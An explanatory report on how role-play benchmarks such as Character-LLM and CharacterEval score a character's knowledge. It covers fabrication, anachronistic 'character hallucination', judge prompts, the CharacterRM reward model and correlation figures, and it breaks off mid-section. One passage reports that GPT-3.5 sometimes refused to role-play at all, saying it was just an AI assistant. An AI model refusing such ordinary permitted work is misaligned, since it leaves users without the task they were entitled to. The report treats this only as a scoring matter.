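# How role-play benchmarks measure what a character knows: hallucination, knowledge exposure and refusal in Character-LLM, CharacterEval and later tests

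## What counts as a hallucination when a model plays a character?

A role-playing model is a language model that a developer or user has prompted or trained to speak as a particular character, such as Beethoven, Hermione Granger or a shopkeeper in a video game. The model usually works from a profile, a written description of the character that may be a paragraph or an encyclopedia article. The source work is the novel, script or historical record that the character comes from, and it determines what is true of the character.

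Role-play made up about 52% of the text that openly available models handled in 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, according to *State of AI* (2026). *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) lists games, tutoring and companionship among the uses. It also cites a 2025 count of more than 25 million monthly users for the companion service Character.AI. That count is out of date because the company has since filed for bankruptcy, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

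The character's knowledge matters in all of these uses. A player notices when a guard repeats a whisper from the next room. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, found that characters played by openly available models often use speech they could not have heard. A pupil interviewing a simulated Beethoven will probably not notice when the character makes something up.

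### Why a truth check is not enough

In most work on language models, a hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact. In role-play, this definition includes some statements that shouldn't count as hallucinations and misses some that should.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) coined the term "character hallucination" in *Character-LLM*. They asked several models playing Beethoven how to write a quicksort, a standard sorting routine, in Python. Alpaca 7B, a small general-purpose model, explained how. Even a correct explanation would be a failure here, because Beethoven died in 1827 and Python appeared in 1991. The model they had trained to play Beethoven replied that it did not understand the question. This was the right reply for Beethoven, though almost certainly false of the model itself. Another copy, trained without scenes in which the character is puzzled by things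 he doesn't know, answered the question. Checking only whether replies are true would therefore favour a correct explanation of quicksort over the reply that suits Beethoven.

A fabrication is a statement about the character or their world that the source work contradicts or does not support. A character hallucination is a reply that shows knowledge the character could not have, even if the statement is true. Evaluators can catch a fabrication by comparing the reply with the source work, but to catch a character hallucination they have to decide what the character could know, which is sometimes harder. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, point out that avoiding character hallucination also takes a different skill from the model, which has to recognize the limit of the character's knowledge and then suppress a fact it is able to produce.

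Questions are in scope if the character could answer them and out of scope if the character could not. For a character inside a story, this boundary moves as the plot advances. *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (Sadeq, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Harry Potter talking about the Patronus charm in his first year at school, before he has learned it. The paper calls this temporal hallucination. A question about the charm is out of scope for Harry in his first year but in scope a few years later. The paper uses "cross-universe hallucination" for a character who knows about somebody else's story.

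A single reply can contain both errors. Sadeq and colleagues asked an ordinary prompted model playing Anakin Skywalker of *Star Wars* how his friendship with Spock had influenced him, and it praised Spock as a wise mentor. Anakin should never have heard of Spock, and the friendship does not exist in *Star Wars* or *Star Trek*.

### Six outcomes

The table shows what can happen when someone questions a simulated Beethoven. The first four examples draw on replies in Shao and colleagues' paper, and the last two are illustrations.

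| Outcome | Example | Is the reply true? | Is it right for the character? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recall | Asked about his father, Beethoven describes Johann, a harsh and demanding man | Yes | Yes |
| Fabrication | Asked about his mother, he says she worked as a seamstress during his early years in Vienna | No | No |
| True answer to an out-of-scope question (character hallucination) | Asked for a quicksort in Python, he explains how to write one | Yes, if the code works | No |
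| Proper refusal | Asked the same thing, he is puzzled and asks what the words mean | Not of the model | Yes |
| Over-refusal | Asked who taught him composition in Bonn, he professes not to know | Not of Beethoven | No: he knew Christian Gottlob Neefe well |
| Invented detail on which the source is silent | Asked about his late-night lessons as a boy, he recalls how cold the keys were | Nobody can tell | Researchers disagree |

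The story that Beethoven's mother supported him in Vienna as a seamstress is a plausible fabrication. She died in Bonn in July 1787, and he did not settle in Vienna until November 1792, but a reader needs both dates to see the error. The same reply also gives a vivid account of his father's harshness, which Shao and colleagues praise as closer to how a real person would answer. A single mark for the whole reply cannot separate the good recall from the fabrication.

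A character can also refuse a question and still reveal knowledge it shouldn't have. In a test by Shao and colleagues, ChatGPT playing Beethoven said he was not familiar with "this 'Python'", but then compared composing music with arranging the elements in a sorting algorithm. The wording of a refusal can also reveal such knowledge. The scoring instructions in *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (2024) count "I don't know about A because A is beyond my era" as a wrong answer. This rule is strict but sound, because a character who can place Python after his own lifetime evidently knows something about it.

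### When the source is silent

The last row of the table is the hardest to classify. The cold keys count as a fabrication under the definition above because nothing in the record supports them, but nothing contradicts them either. The record does include a boy being dragged from his bed to the keyboard at night, and an actor playing him would have to invent the other details.

Sadeq and colleagues take a strict view: a character should show a lack of knowledge about things the script does not support. Their system treats unsupported claims as likely hallucinations. This approach is practical because a person or a program can check whether the script supports a claim, whereas plausibility is subjective. Also, a history pupil who takes an unsupported detail such as the cold keys as fact has learned something that nobody knows to be true.

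A strict ban on invention can also make replies less informative and less like the character. In the same paper, Sadeq and colleagues tested a method that rewrites each reply to remove every fact absent from the retrieved script passages. On a seven-point scale, human raters scored it above plain prompting for factuality (6.0 against 4.9), but below it for informativeness (5.2 against 5.8) and for sounding like the character (4.3 against 5.2). These numbers overstate the harm from banning invention, because the filter also deletes true facts that the search missed. In tests on trick questions with GPT-3.5, the number of *supported* facts per reply fell from 3.8 to 2.8. RoleFact, the researchers' own method, keeps a fact without retrieved support if the model affirms it often enough when asked repeatedly. It brought the count back up to 3.7, with a higher share of supported facts than either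 alternative. Much of the detail lost to the filter was therefore probably accurate, but that doesn't as easily explain why the replies sounded less like the character.

Some questions about fictional and historical characters have no answer that the evidence supports. Sadeq and colleagues, for example, asked for Hagrid's fondest memory of Harry, Ron and Hermione. Two of the four methods gave an adventure with Norbert the dragon and two gave standing by Buckbeak the hippogriff, but the films do not show which he treasured more. Similarly, Beethoven visited Vienna in early 1787, when Mozart lived there, and historians still disagree about whether they met. Beethoven would have known, so "I don't know" is the wrong answer for the character, but both "yes" and "no" go beyond the evidence.

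The way people build these models also supports the lenient view. Shao and colleagues trained theirs on scenes that another language model had expanded from Wikipedia passages, with what they call "manufactured details". A model trained on invented dialogue will keep inventing, and much of its vividness comes from that invention. The strict rule is also nearly useless for a character that a user made up recently, since a short profile leaves out almost everything. *FURINA* (2025), a benchmark that covers both established and newly invented characters, defines hallucination differently for each. For established characters, it means misstating known facts, while for new ones it means failing to stay consistent with the context the model has received. Under the second definition, a new detail presumably doesn't count as a hallucination unless it contradicts that context.

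It seems reasonable to apply the strict rule to a simulated historical figure in a classroom and the lenient one to a companion character. But fabrication rates from two benchmarks are hard to compare if one uses the strict rule, the other uses the lenient one, and neither choice is stated. A model that freely invents details could look reckless on the first benchmark and excellent on the second with the same replies.

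### One word for several errors

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for different rows of the table, and sometimes for something outside it. The survey *From Persona to Personalization* (2024) defines character hallucination as responding in ways that do not fit the assigned role. Read literally, that would include a wrong tone of voice, but the survey's example is about knowledge: Shakespeare should know nothing about World War II.

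*CharacterGLM* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a paper introducing a family of Chinese role-playing models, counts anachronisms separately from hallucinations. Ten annotators held long conversations with each of 11 models and rated them from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including "correctness", defined as freedom from hallucinations. An ancient character who talks about modern things is instead counted in a tally of "out-of-character" replies. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tied on correctness at 4.87, but annotators marked 16.8% of GPT-3.5's replies as out of character and only 3.5% of GPT-4's. Not all of that gap is anachronism, since the tally includes any break with the character's profile. Still, a reader who judged hallucination by correctness alone would conclude that the two models were equally good.

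The "interactive hallucination" of Kong, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *SHARP*, is further off still. It concerns whom a character agrees with. Kong and colleagues took everyday claims from a database of common knowledge, turned half of them false, and had side characters put them to the protagonist for approval. Another model then labelled each answer as for, against or neutral. Failing to reject a false claim counts as sycophancy, and failing to accept a true one counts as adversarial behavior. The headline score rewards these errors when they follow the story's friendships:

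- for a friend of the protagonist, the sycophancy rate minus the adversarial rate;
- for an enemy, the adversarial rate minus the sycophancy rate.

SHARP's final score is an average over the side characters. A model playing Harry Potter scores well if it agrees with Ron's false claims and disputes Malfoy's true ones, while a model that judges every claim correctly makes neither kind of error and scores zero. Kong and colleagues say these behaviors are not entirely errors, and would ideally like a model to have both a high score and a low error rate. SHARP therefore tests loyalty between characters, which is sensible to measure, but it reveals very little about whether the model recalls the source work or keeps to what Harry could know.

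### Who gives the marks

Unless a test is multiple choice, a person or a program has to read the replies. In the oldest method, a person rates each reply for one named quality on a whole-number scale, typically from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7. Human raters catch subtle slips, but they are expensive and may disagree with each other.

A judge model is a language model that rates a character's replies. It receives the reply, often the character's profile, and written instructions on what to look for, and it returns a score or a verdict. Some judgments are much easier than others. Kong and colleagues needed their judge, GPT-3.5, only to tell whether an answer agreed with a simple claim, and in a check on part of the data it was right 94% of the time in Chinese and 92% in English. Deciding whether Beethoven's mother ever sewed for a living in Vienna is harder because the judge may not know the relevant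 facts.

A reward model is a judge trained on human ratings to give scores close to those a person would give. The best-known example in role-play is CharacterRM, from the 2024 Chinese benchmark CharacterEval. Wang and colleagues report that its scores follow human judgments more closely than GPT-4's do. They add that reward models tend to transfer poorly and often need retraining to score a new kind of character or a new quality.

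"More closely" here means a higher correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how two sets of scores move together. Pearson correlation measures how nearly the pairs of scores fall on a straight line. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so it depends only on how similarly the two judges order the replies. Suppose people give five models average marks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge model gives them 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 7.0. Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is identical. Pearson correlation is only about 0.75 because the judge gives the first four models nearly the same score and the fifth a much higher one.

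Neither number measures whether the judge's marks are too high or too low overall. A judge that added two points to every human mark would score 1 on both, but would rate many fabrications as acceptable.

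## How does Character-LLM score memory and hallucination?

In *Character-LLM*, Shao and colleagues introduced the term "character hallucination" and a way to score it. A judge model reads a character's replies and rates them from 1 to 7 on memory and, separately, on avoiding hallucination. Shao and colleagues devised these scales to check whether a new training method had worked, but other researchers have kept using parts of the test. *RoleMRC* (2025), a benchmark in which characters answer questions about short passages, reuses the questions from *Character-LLM*, and Han and colleagues built on the paper's idea of hallucination in 2026.

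### Training the characters

The nine characters are Beethoven, Julius Caesar, Cleopatra, Isaac Newton, Socrates, Spartacus, Martin Luther King Jr., Hermione Granger and Lord Voldemort. For each one, Shao and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, on texts about that character alone. This kept each copy from picking up what the other characters know.

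GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, wrote the training texts. Shao and colleagues gave it a passage from the character's Wikipedia article and told it to imagine 20 scenes that fit. It then expanded each scene into a short script that included the main character's private thoughts. One passage about Beethoven's childhood lists his teachers and mentions lessons late at night. In the resulting scene, his father holds up the Mozart children as an example while the boy silently wishes he could be a normal child. The Beethoven scripts contain about 663,000 words, many times the length of the article, so GPT-3.5 must have invented most of their content.

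These scenes teach a model what Beethoven knows, but they don't stop it from using everything else LLaMA learned in training. To discourage this, Shao and colleagues added fewer than 100 "protective scenes" per character, alongside well over a thousand others. In a protective scene, a stranger asks trick questions about people the character never met or things that did not exist in that era, and the character responds with confusion or irritation. The model keeps the knowledge but learns to respond as if it were missing. Shao and colleagues observed that the models' answers to new trick questions also expressed ignorance.

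Character-LLM's evidence for the protective scenes is the quicksort question, which the Beethoven model answered only when trained without them. The paper also says that the scenes did not interfere with the rest of the portrayal, but it reports no measurement of this, such as the number of questions the model should have answered but didn't.

One question to one character is weak evidence, as other replies in the paper's appendix show. Alpaca 7B, which was not trained on protective scenes, explained quicksort when playing Beethoven. When playing King, however, it said it didn't understand the question and asked the interviewer to rephrase it. Anyone who tested only King would think Alpaca was well protected. The models trained on protective scenes also made mistakes. Asked about the car he drove yesterday, the Caesar model described a "Quadracycle" that was fast and reliable but expensive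 to maintain. The Socrates model said that he feels excited when he takes a plane, because he has never been on one.

### The interviews

ChatGPT wrote the interview questions from a list of topics that covered the character's past, relationships, preferences and views of the world. The single-turn set has 857 questions, between 82 and 123 for each character, and the models answered each one with no memory of earlier questions. Another 450 questions, 50 per character, belong to multi-turn interviews. Shao and colleagues say they examined the questions for one character by hand and removed the off-topic ones. Elsewhere they describe the single-turn questions for every character as manually curated, so it is unclear how thoroughly they checked the questions for the other eight.

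In the multi-turn interviews, ChatGPT played a curious man who had read the character's profile. Shao and colleagues told it to ask follow-up questions whenever the character dodged by answering without detail. This is useful when the character is only pretending not to know something, but it can also push a character who has run out of real memories to invent some, because that is the easiest way to satisfy the interviewer.

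Character-LLM compares its trained models with three prompted ones: Alpaca 7B, Vicuna 7B and ChatGPT. Each prompted model received a paragraph about the character and an instruction to answer with all of the character's knowledge, but no instruction to be ignorant of anything else. The comparison is therefore a little unfair on hallucination, because only the trained models had learned to show ignorance. Shao and colleagues argue that prompting can't completely solve the problem, and they may be right, but this prompt doesn't address it.

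The setting of the interviews also makes it harder to judge what a character could know. In their published example code, Shao and colleagues place the character in a coffee shop with "a man from the 21st century". The printed replies suggest that the interviews used something similar. Cleopatra ends one by privately reflecting on her visitor from the 21st century, and one of the prompted Newtons mistakenly introduces himself as the modern man and the interviewer as the one from the 17th century. A Newton who knows that his visitor comes from the future can reasonably say that cars did not exist "in my time", but without that setting, the same words would reveal knowledge he shouldn't have.

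### The two judge prompts

GPT-3.5 also served as the judge. It rated five qualities, one at a time: memorization, hallucination, personality, values and stability (staying in character over a long conversation). For each quality, it received the profile, the setting, the conversation, a criterion and a list of steps, and it had to write out its reasoning before giving a score. Shao and colleagues averaged the five scores to measure overall believability.

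The memorization score has a different name inside the prompt, "Factual Correctness (1-7)". The judge follows these steps:

1. Identify the key points about the character in the conversation.
2. Compare the replies with the profile, the setting and "known facts about the character".
3. Check whether the replies give details or could apply to any character. Details raise the score.
4. Give a mark from 1 to 7.

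Step 3 makes sense because a model can avoid nearly every factual error by being vague, as Alpaca was when its Beethoven described a father who had always encouraged his musical dreams. But the prompt's stated reason for the step, that "detailed responses are more factual", is wrong as a general rule, because each added detail is another chance to make a mistake.

The hallucination prompt has the criterion "Avoiding Hallucination (1-7)", so a high mark is good, even though the results call the quality simply "hallucination". Its steps are:

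1. Read the conversation and identify what the character knows.
2. Find the knowledge that the replies use.
3. Compare that knowledge with the profile. Give a lower score if any of it contradicts the character's identity, and a higher score otherwise.
4. Give a mark from 1 to 7.

Character-LLM doesn't give the judge a list of what the character knows, so the judge has to infer it. Step 1 directs it to the conversation, which includes the replies it is supposed to be judging. If Caesar talks about his Quadracycle, that reply becomes evidence that Caesar knows about Quadracycles. In practice the judge probably relies on the profile and its own general knowledge instead. That should be enough for Beethoven and Python, because the dates settle the question. It is much less helpful for Hermione, because a profile that covers her whole story doesn't show what she had learned by her second year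 at school.

Under the "otherwise" in step 3, a reply that uses no forbidden knowledge earns a higher score whether it is accurate, invented or empty. If Beethoven claimed not to know who taught him composition, he would do well on this scale, and only the memory scale could penalize him. But the memory scale could also penalize a proper refusal such as "I don't understand what you mean", which contains no facts about Beethoven and could come from anybody. Shao and colleagues describe no exemption from the memory score for out-of-scope questions, so the right answer to the quicksort question could raise one score and lower the other.

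### Could the judge have caught the seamstress?

The trained Beethoven's reply about his parents is a good test of these prompts. It describes a gentle mother who sews in Vienna and a harsh father. Shao and colleagues use it to illustrate good memory and prefer it to ChatGPT's reply, which they found correct about the father but very close to Wikipedia's wording.

The part about Vienna is impossible, since his mother died five years before he settled there. Beethoven's claim that his father did not support his musical career isn't quite right either. Johann was a harsh teacher, but he was eager for his son to have a career, and the posters for Ludwig's first public concert understated his age by a year to make him look more of a prodigy.

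A judge following the memory prompt would first pick out the main points, such as the gentle mother, the sewing in Vienna and the harsh father, then compare them with the profile. Shao and colleagues don't state how long the judge's profile was, but the prompted models got a paragraph. A paragraph on Beethoven would surely mention Vienna and might mention his father's strict lessons, so the reply would look consistent. The paragraph would be less likely to include the date of his mother's death. Even with the full Wikipedia article, the judge would have to connect her death with his move to Vienna, which appears several paragraphs away.

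The instruction to compare the reply with known facts gives the judge another chance to catch the error, but only if it recalls when she died and checks the reply against that date. If the judge misses the error, the seamstress counts in the reply's favor at step 3, because she is a specific, vivid detail that could not apply to just any composer. Removing her would make the reply more accurate but also more generic, and the prompt rewards the detailed version.

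The judge is even less likely to catch the error with the hallucination prompt. Beethoven could know what his mother did for a living, so the subject is within his knowledge, and sewing in 18th-century Vienna contradicts nothing about his identity. Under step 3, the reply deserves a higher score. Shao and colleagues don't report the judge's scores for this reply, so the judge may have detected the error anyway. But neither prompt required it to check the claim against anything that would have revealed the error.

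### The results

Shao and colleagues present their scores in a chart without printed numbers. They report that the trained models beat the same-sized Alpaca and Vicuna on memorization, hallucination, personality and stability, and roughly matched the much larger ChatGPT. The trained models did worse at reflecting their characters' values. Shao and colleagues suspect this was because the models gave shorter replies. If so, length could have affected the memory score as well, since the memory prompt explicitly rewards detail.

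The chart also combines in-scope and out-of-scope questions, which Shao and colleagues do not report separately. Most of their topics, such as the character's past and relationships, give a model little opportunity to reveal modern knowledge. Suppose that 10 of 100 questions are out of scope, and that the judge gives 1 to every reply that reveals modern knowledge and 6 to every other reply. A model that reveals modern knowledge only on the ten out-of-scope questions, but on all of them, would average 5.5, while a model that never reveals any would average 6.0. A difference of half a point on the chart could therefore separate a model that fails every question testing for character hallucination from one that passes them all.

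Later tests give the judge more guidance. In *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*, the judge for out-of-scope questions receives the character's true memory and a statement that the character could not know what the question mentions. The judge in *RoleMRC* also marks down a character who refuses to answer a question within their knowledge.

The printed replies make the tie with ChatGPT harder to interpret. In ChatGPT's reply about the Society for the Promotion of Elfish Welfare, Hermione correctly recalls founding it in her fourth year at Hogwarts. In the trained model's reply, she joined it after researching an article. The trained King model gave a detailed account of the march on Washington for "jobs and freedom", including the names of three ministers who organized it, but dated it to 1968, even though one of its training scenes has the right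 year, 1963. These are only a few examples, and ChatGPT also made plenty of errors, but they show that a model's memories can be specific, as Shao and colleagues say theirs were, and still be unreliable.

### One model in every role

Character-LLM used GPT-3.5 to write the training scenes, including the protective ones. It also used the model, under the name ChatGPT, to write the questions, conduct the long interviews and serve as a baseline for the trained models. The same model then scored all the replies, including its own.

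This could have biased the scores in either direction. A judge might favour its own replies, which would help ChatGPT, or replies from models trained on its writing, which would help the trained characters. GPT-3.5 could also have made the same error as both writer and judge. For example, it could have written a training scene in which Beethoven's mother sewed for a living in Vienna, then accepted that claim when scoring. Shao and colleagues don't trace where the claim came from, so this remains a possibility. Apart from the Wikipedia material, nothing in the procedure would reliably correct an error that GPT-3.5 made in both roles.

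Such a mistake went unchallenged in one of the long interviews. ChatGPT asked the trained Beethoven how he first met Mozart, although historians don't know whether they ever met. Beethoven described a childhood meeting and said they didn't meet again until years later, when he was a well-known composer. But Mozart died in 1791, before Beethoven moved to Vienna. ChatGPT did not object, and repeated the later meeting in one of its next questions. Beethoven also said that his piano sonatas nos. 14 to 21 were "published posthumously". This is a fabrication, because they include the *Moonlight* and *Waldstein* sonatas, which both appeared during his lifetime. It is also a character hallucination, because Beethoven could not have known what was published after his death.

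ChatGPT's job in that conversation was to get Beethoven to talk, and Shao and colleagues had not told it to correct him. Its failure to object is therefore weak evidence about how it would behave as a judge. But a person checking the transcript against a biography would have found both errors quickly.

### Why there were no human raters

Shao and colleagues did not ask people to rate the replies, explaining that the public may not know the characters well enough to judge how they are portrayed. This concern is fair for values and personality but less convincing for facts, because a rater who knows nothing about Beethoven can still look up when his mother died.

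The same objection applies to GPT-3.5. Shao and colleagues write that the judge needs a deep understanding of the characters, but they don't test whether their judge had it. They say step-by-step prompts gave more reliable results than plain ones in preliminary experiments, but they don't explain how they measured reliability.

Character-LLM provides a large collection of example replies instead of human ratings, on the grounds that the examples are more informative. They are the most useful part of the paper for anyone who wants to know what the models did, but they needed a more careful check. In the appendix, the answers to a question about where the character comes from are identical for Caesar, Socrates and Cleopatra. As a result, all four models seem to have placed Socrates in the Roman world or the 21st century, and Vicuna's Socrates introduces himself as Julius Caesar. This is almost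 certainly a copying error, and it may not have affected the scores.

### A copied prompt that changed its meaning

*Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapts the five scales to 68 invented characters, whose careers and traits come from the video game *The Sims*. Its raters were four master's students in computer science. Invented characters are easier for people to rate because each profile contains everything there is to know about its character.

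Yang and colleagues use nearly the same memory prompt as Shao and colleagues, including the claim that detailed replies are more factual. In the hallucination prompt, however, they ask whether the reply *reflects* things that the character doesn't know, whereas Shao and colleagues asked whether it *avoids* saying them. This change reverses the meaning of a high mark, and they repeat it in the last step by asking how well the reply "reflects the hallucination of the character". Yet in step 3 they still tell the judge to give a lower score when knowledge contradicts the character's identity, and in the introduction they still define 1 as the worst mark.

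Caesar's Quadracycle reply should score close to 7 under the criterion and the last step, because it strongly reflects knowledge he couldn't have, but close to 1 under step 3. Shao and colleagues had asked the judge to write out its reasoning before scoring, but Yang and colleagues asked only for scores, so their judge's output would not show which instruction it had followed.

Yang and colleagues treat a high hallucination score as good in their results. SimsChat, the model they trained, came first on hallucination, with 6.19 from the judge and 6.20 from the human raters. Across all ten models, the judge's hallucination scores have a correlation of about 0.93 with the human ones, so the judge seems to have applied the scale as Yang and colleagues intended, despite their wording. But its hallucination scores correlate almost as strongly with its *memory* scores, at about 0.92, so it may simply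 have given higher marks to the models it rated well in general. A judge that followed the wording more literally could have ranked the models in the opposite order.

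## What do CharacterEval's three knowledge scores measure?

Yang and colleagues' judge ranked models in nearly the same order for memory and for hallucination, so it may have been scoring one general quality both times. *CharacterEval* (Tu, Fan and colleagues, 2024) includes enough figures to examine this possibility more closely. It divides a character's knowledge into three scores and reports all three for the same 15 models from two judges, GPT-4 and the paper's own reward model, CharacterRM.

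### Continuing a scene from the script

CharacterEval contains 1,785 conversations featuring 77 characters from Chinese novels and scripts. GPT-4 cut each source work into complete episodes and extracted the dialogue, the setting and the characters' actions. Tu and colleagues kept stretches of at least six lines in which only two characters speak, and human annotators discarded the poor ones. The character profiles come from Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia.

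In one conversation, Tong Xiangyu, who runs the Tongfu Inn in the sitcom *My Own Swordsman*, asks her accountant Lü Xiucai whether he has settled yesterday's accounts. He says he supposes so. She takes the ledger, slaps it on the counter and asks if he calls that settled. A model playing Lü would receive his profile and the conversation so far, then write his next line.

Each example is one such moment, so a single conversation supplies several. The paper reports 6,811 training examples and 4,564 test examples. The *CharacterEval* repository lists 23,020 in total, about twice the paper's total, and doesn't explain the difference.

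The earlier lines always come from the script, even where the model would have said something else, so a model never has to support a fact it invented in an earlier reply. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *DMT-RoleBench* that this setup mainly tests whether a model can mimic a character from the context, which isn't how people use these models. In their benchmark, another model holds a live conversation with the character.

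Tu and colleagues use a judge to score 12 qualities, including fluency, empathy and the three kinds of knowledge, but they score each example on only some of these because a single line can't show all of them. For example, in Lü's real answer to Tong, he looks at the ledger and says "Huh?", which is in character but shows no knowledge. A reply that mentioned his failed examinations would show plenty of knowledge but sound absurd. Tu and colleagues don't explain how they matched qualities to examples, or how many replies each average covers.

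### The three definitions

Knowledge exposure measures how much knowledge a reply shows, whether or not that knowledge is correct. Tu and colleagues include it because a reply has to contain some knowledge before anyone can assess it. Exposure is therefore more a precondition for assessment than a merit in itself, although a higher score counts as better.

Knowledge accuracy measures whether the knowledge in a reply matches the character's profile. Knowledge hallucination measures whether the character stays consistent with their identity and avoids responding to questions that involve knowledge they don't have. A higher hallucination score is better too. Tu and colleagues describe the model with the highest score as having "minimal knowledge hallucinations".

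Suppose Tong asks Lü what he did before he came to the inn. According to his profile, he is a prefect's grandson who repeatedly failed the imperial examinations, fell into poverty and sold the family estate. If he tells her this, he should do well on all three scores. If he claims that he passed at the first attempt and became a magistrate, he still shows a lot of knowledge, but it is wrong. If he only mutters "this and that", he shows almost nothing. It isn't clear what accuracy score that answer should get, but nothing in it should lower his hallucination score.

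The false claim about the examinations would probably lower the hallucination score as well as the accuracy score, because being a failed scholar is part of who Lü is. The two definitions overlap, so some correlation between the scores is inevitable. But if Lü invented a name for his childhood tutor, which wouldn't change his identity, neither half of the hallucination definition would clearly cover it. The error could then go unpenalized by this score, just as the seamstress could in *Character-LLM*.

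A reply can also satisfy one half of the definition and fail the other. GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that it was just an AI assistant and could not role-play. This reveals no knowledge the character shouldn't have, but it completely abandons the character's identity. Both judges scored GPT-3.5 lowest on hallucination by a wide margin. CharacterRM gave it 2.21, compared with 2.63 for the next-lowest model. Tu and colleagues attribute its weak results in general to these refusals, so at least part of its low hallucination score is probably a penalty for breaking character.

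Even a character's identity can be a poor guide to what they know. Tong's profile quotes her saying that she is no Huang Rong and has no "Brother Jing", two characters in Jin Yong's 1950s novel *The Legend of the Condor Heroes*. Sadeq and colleagues call knowledge of other people's stories cross-universe hallucination, and a judge that penalized it would penalize Tong for repeating a line from her own profile.

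### Few questions that the character couldn't answer

Testing the second half of the hallucination definition requires out-of-scope questions, and scenes from novels and scripts probably contain few of them. Tong and Lü, for example, live in the same world and talk about the accounts, so neither has any reason to ask the other about Python. One character might ask about a secret that the other hasn't learned yet, but most dialogue doesn't depend on that.

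Later benchmarks have had to deliberately add questions that test the limits of a character's knowledge. In *CHARACTERBENCH*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) reuse CharacterEval's test conversations as part of a much larger collection. They argue that an open-ended conversation rarely brings out the particular quality being scored. They wrote their knowledge questions by hand for a different part of the collection, in which people had played the characters. In one, a character from 17th-century England is asked whether he is familiar with computers. Yuan and colleagues likewise made "knowledge boundary" one of the seven purposes for which their questioner can start a conversation.

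The style of the questions also matters. *CharacterCraft*, a Chinese dataset and test from 2025, takes dialogue from novels and rewrites the questions because people don't ordinarily talk the way novels are written. A user chatting with Lü on a phone is far more likely to ask him what a phone is than Tong is.

CharacterEval's hallucination score probably measures mostly whether a character keeps to their identity during an ordinary in-scope conversation. Anyone could check this by labelling each test question in the released data as in or out of scope. If only a small share are out of scope, a model could fail all of those and hardly lower its average, as with Character-LLM's combined scores.

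### From twelve annotators to one reward model

Tu and colleagues recruited 12 annotators, eight men and four women aged 18 to 26, and split them into two groups. Each group rated the models' replies on a five-point scale, giving one rating for each quality chosen for a reply. When the groups' ratings differed, the annotators discussed the reply until they agreed on a rating. A written guide described every quality and gave two examples, one with the highest score and one with the lowest.

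Discussion removes careless mistakes, but it also hides how often people initially disagreed. Tu and colleagues don't report how well the groups agreed before they talked. This matters when evaluating CharacterRM because no judge can perfectly match ratings that are partly random. If 60% of the variation in the ratings reflected real differences between replies and the rest was random, even a perfect judge's scores would have a correlation of only about 0.77 with the ratings.

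CharacterRM starts from Baichuan2-13B-Base, a 13-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Baichuan. Tu and colleagues turned it into a judge as follows:

1. They divided each human rating by 5 to put it between 0 and 1.
2. They gave the model the character's profile, the conversation, the reply and the name of the quality to score.
3. They added a small component that turns the model's final internal state into a number between 0 and 1.
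4. They adjusted a small set of additional weights, over five passes through the training examples, to reduce the squared difference between that number and the human rating.

The last step affects how the judge scores claims when it can't distinguish true from false. Suppose people gave a true claim about Lü's childhood a 5 and an equally plausible false one a 1. If the judge can't tell them apart, it minimizes its average squared error by giving both a 3, for an error of 4. Giving both a 5 would double that. A reward model without the relevant facts will therefore tend to give true and false claims the same middling score. This may be one reason why 14 of the 15 models have hallucination scores between 2.63 and 2.99.

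CharacterRM scores a reply without a correct answer to compare it with. Tu and colleagues chose this design partly to limit the advantage of a model that has memorized the script, since reciting the original line earns no credit. But it means that CharacterRM has only the profile and whatever Baichuan2 learned about the character to go on, and it isn't required to check a reply fact by fact.

### How closely the judges follow people

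This table gives the Pearson correlation of each judge with the human ratings. GPT-4 received one, two or three rated examples in its prompt.

| Score | CharacterRM | GPT-4, one example | GPT-4, two examples | GPT-4, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.509 | 0.241 | 0.332 | 0.407 |
| Accuracy | 0.336 | 0.239 | 0.182 | 0.187 |
| Hallucination | 0.411 | 0.377 | 0.380 | 0.332 |

The square of a Pearson correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a linear fit to the other explains. For CharacterRM, that share is about 26% on exposure, 11% on accuracy and 17% on hallucination. For GPT-4's best results, it is 17%, 6% and 14%. CharacterRM's scores match human scores more closely on all three, though its lead on hallucination is small. Neither judge is much use for deciding whether an individual reply is accurate.

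Of the 12 qualities, CharacterRM is worst at judging accuracy. It is best at judging whether a character's actions suit them, with a correlation of 0.879. CharacterEval puts those actions in brackets, so the judge may have learned an easy cue, such as whether the reply has any brackets. Judging accuracy requires knowledge of the character, such as the fact that Lü never passed the examinations. The paper's overall correlation of 0.631 covers all 12 qualities, so it considerably overstates how well the judge assesses knowledge.

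Tu and colleagues' claim that GPT-4 improves as it receives more examples is true for exposure but not for accuracy, where its correlation fell after the first example, or for hallucination, where it fell after the second. Two or three examples from other conversations can show a judge how much knowledge counts as a lot, but they can't give it the facts of a different character's life.

A model's average score can still be informative when the correlation for single replies is weak, because random errors by the judge largely cancel out over hundreds of replies. Errors that favour a particular style stay in the average, however many replies are scored. For example, a judge that gives replies higher accuracy scores for sounding confident will consistently overrate a confident model.

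CharacterRM's correlations may also overstate how well its scores would match human ratings for a new character. Tu and colleagues split the data into training and test sets by example, so parts of the same conversation could appear in both. For instance, Tong's first question about the accounts could be in the training set and her second in the test set. CharacterRM would then have been trained on human ratings of replies to the first question before scoring replies to the second, with the same profile and much of the same dialogue as input. All 77 characters can appear in both sets. Keeping some characters out of the training set would have shown how much CharacterRM's accuracy depends on training with the characters it scores.

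### Comparing the two judges

Tu and colleagues used CharacterRM for their main results and also reported a second set of scores from GPT-4, prompted with two examples. They don't calculate how the scores relate, but their two result tables give every model's average scores, so Spearman correlations can be calculated from them.

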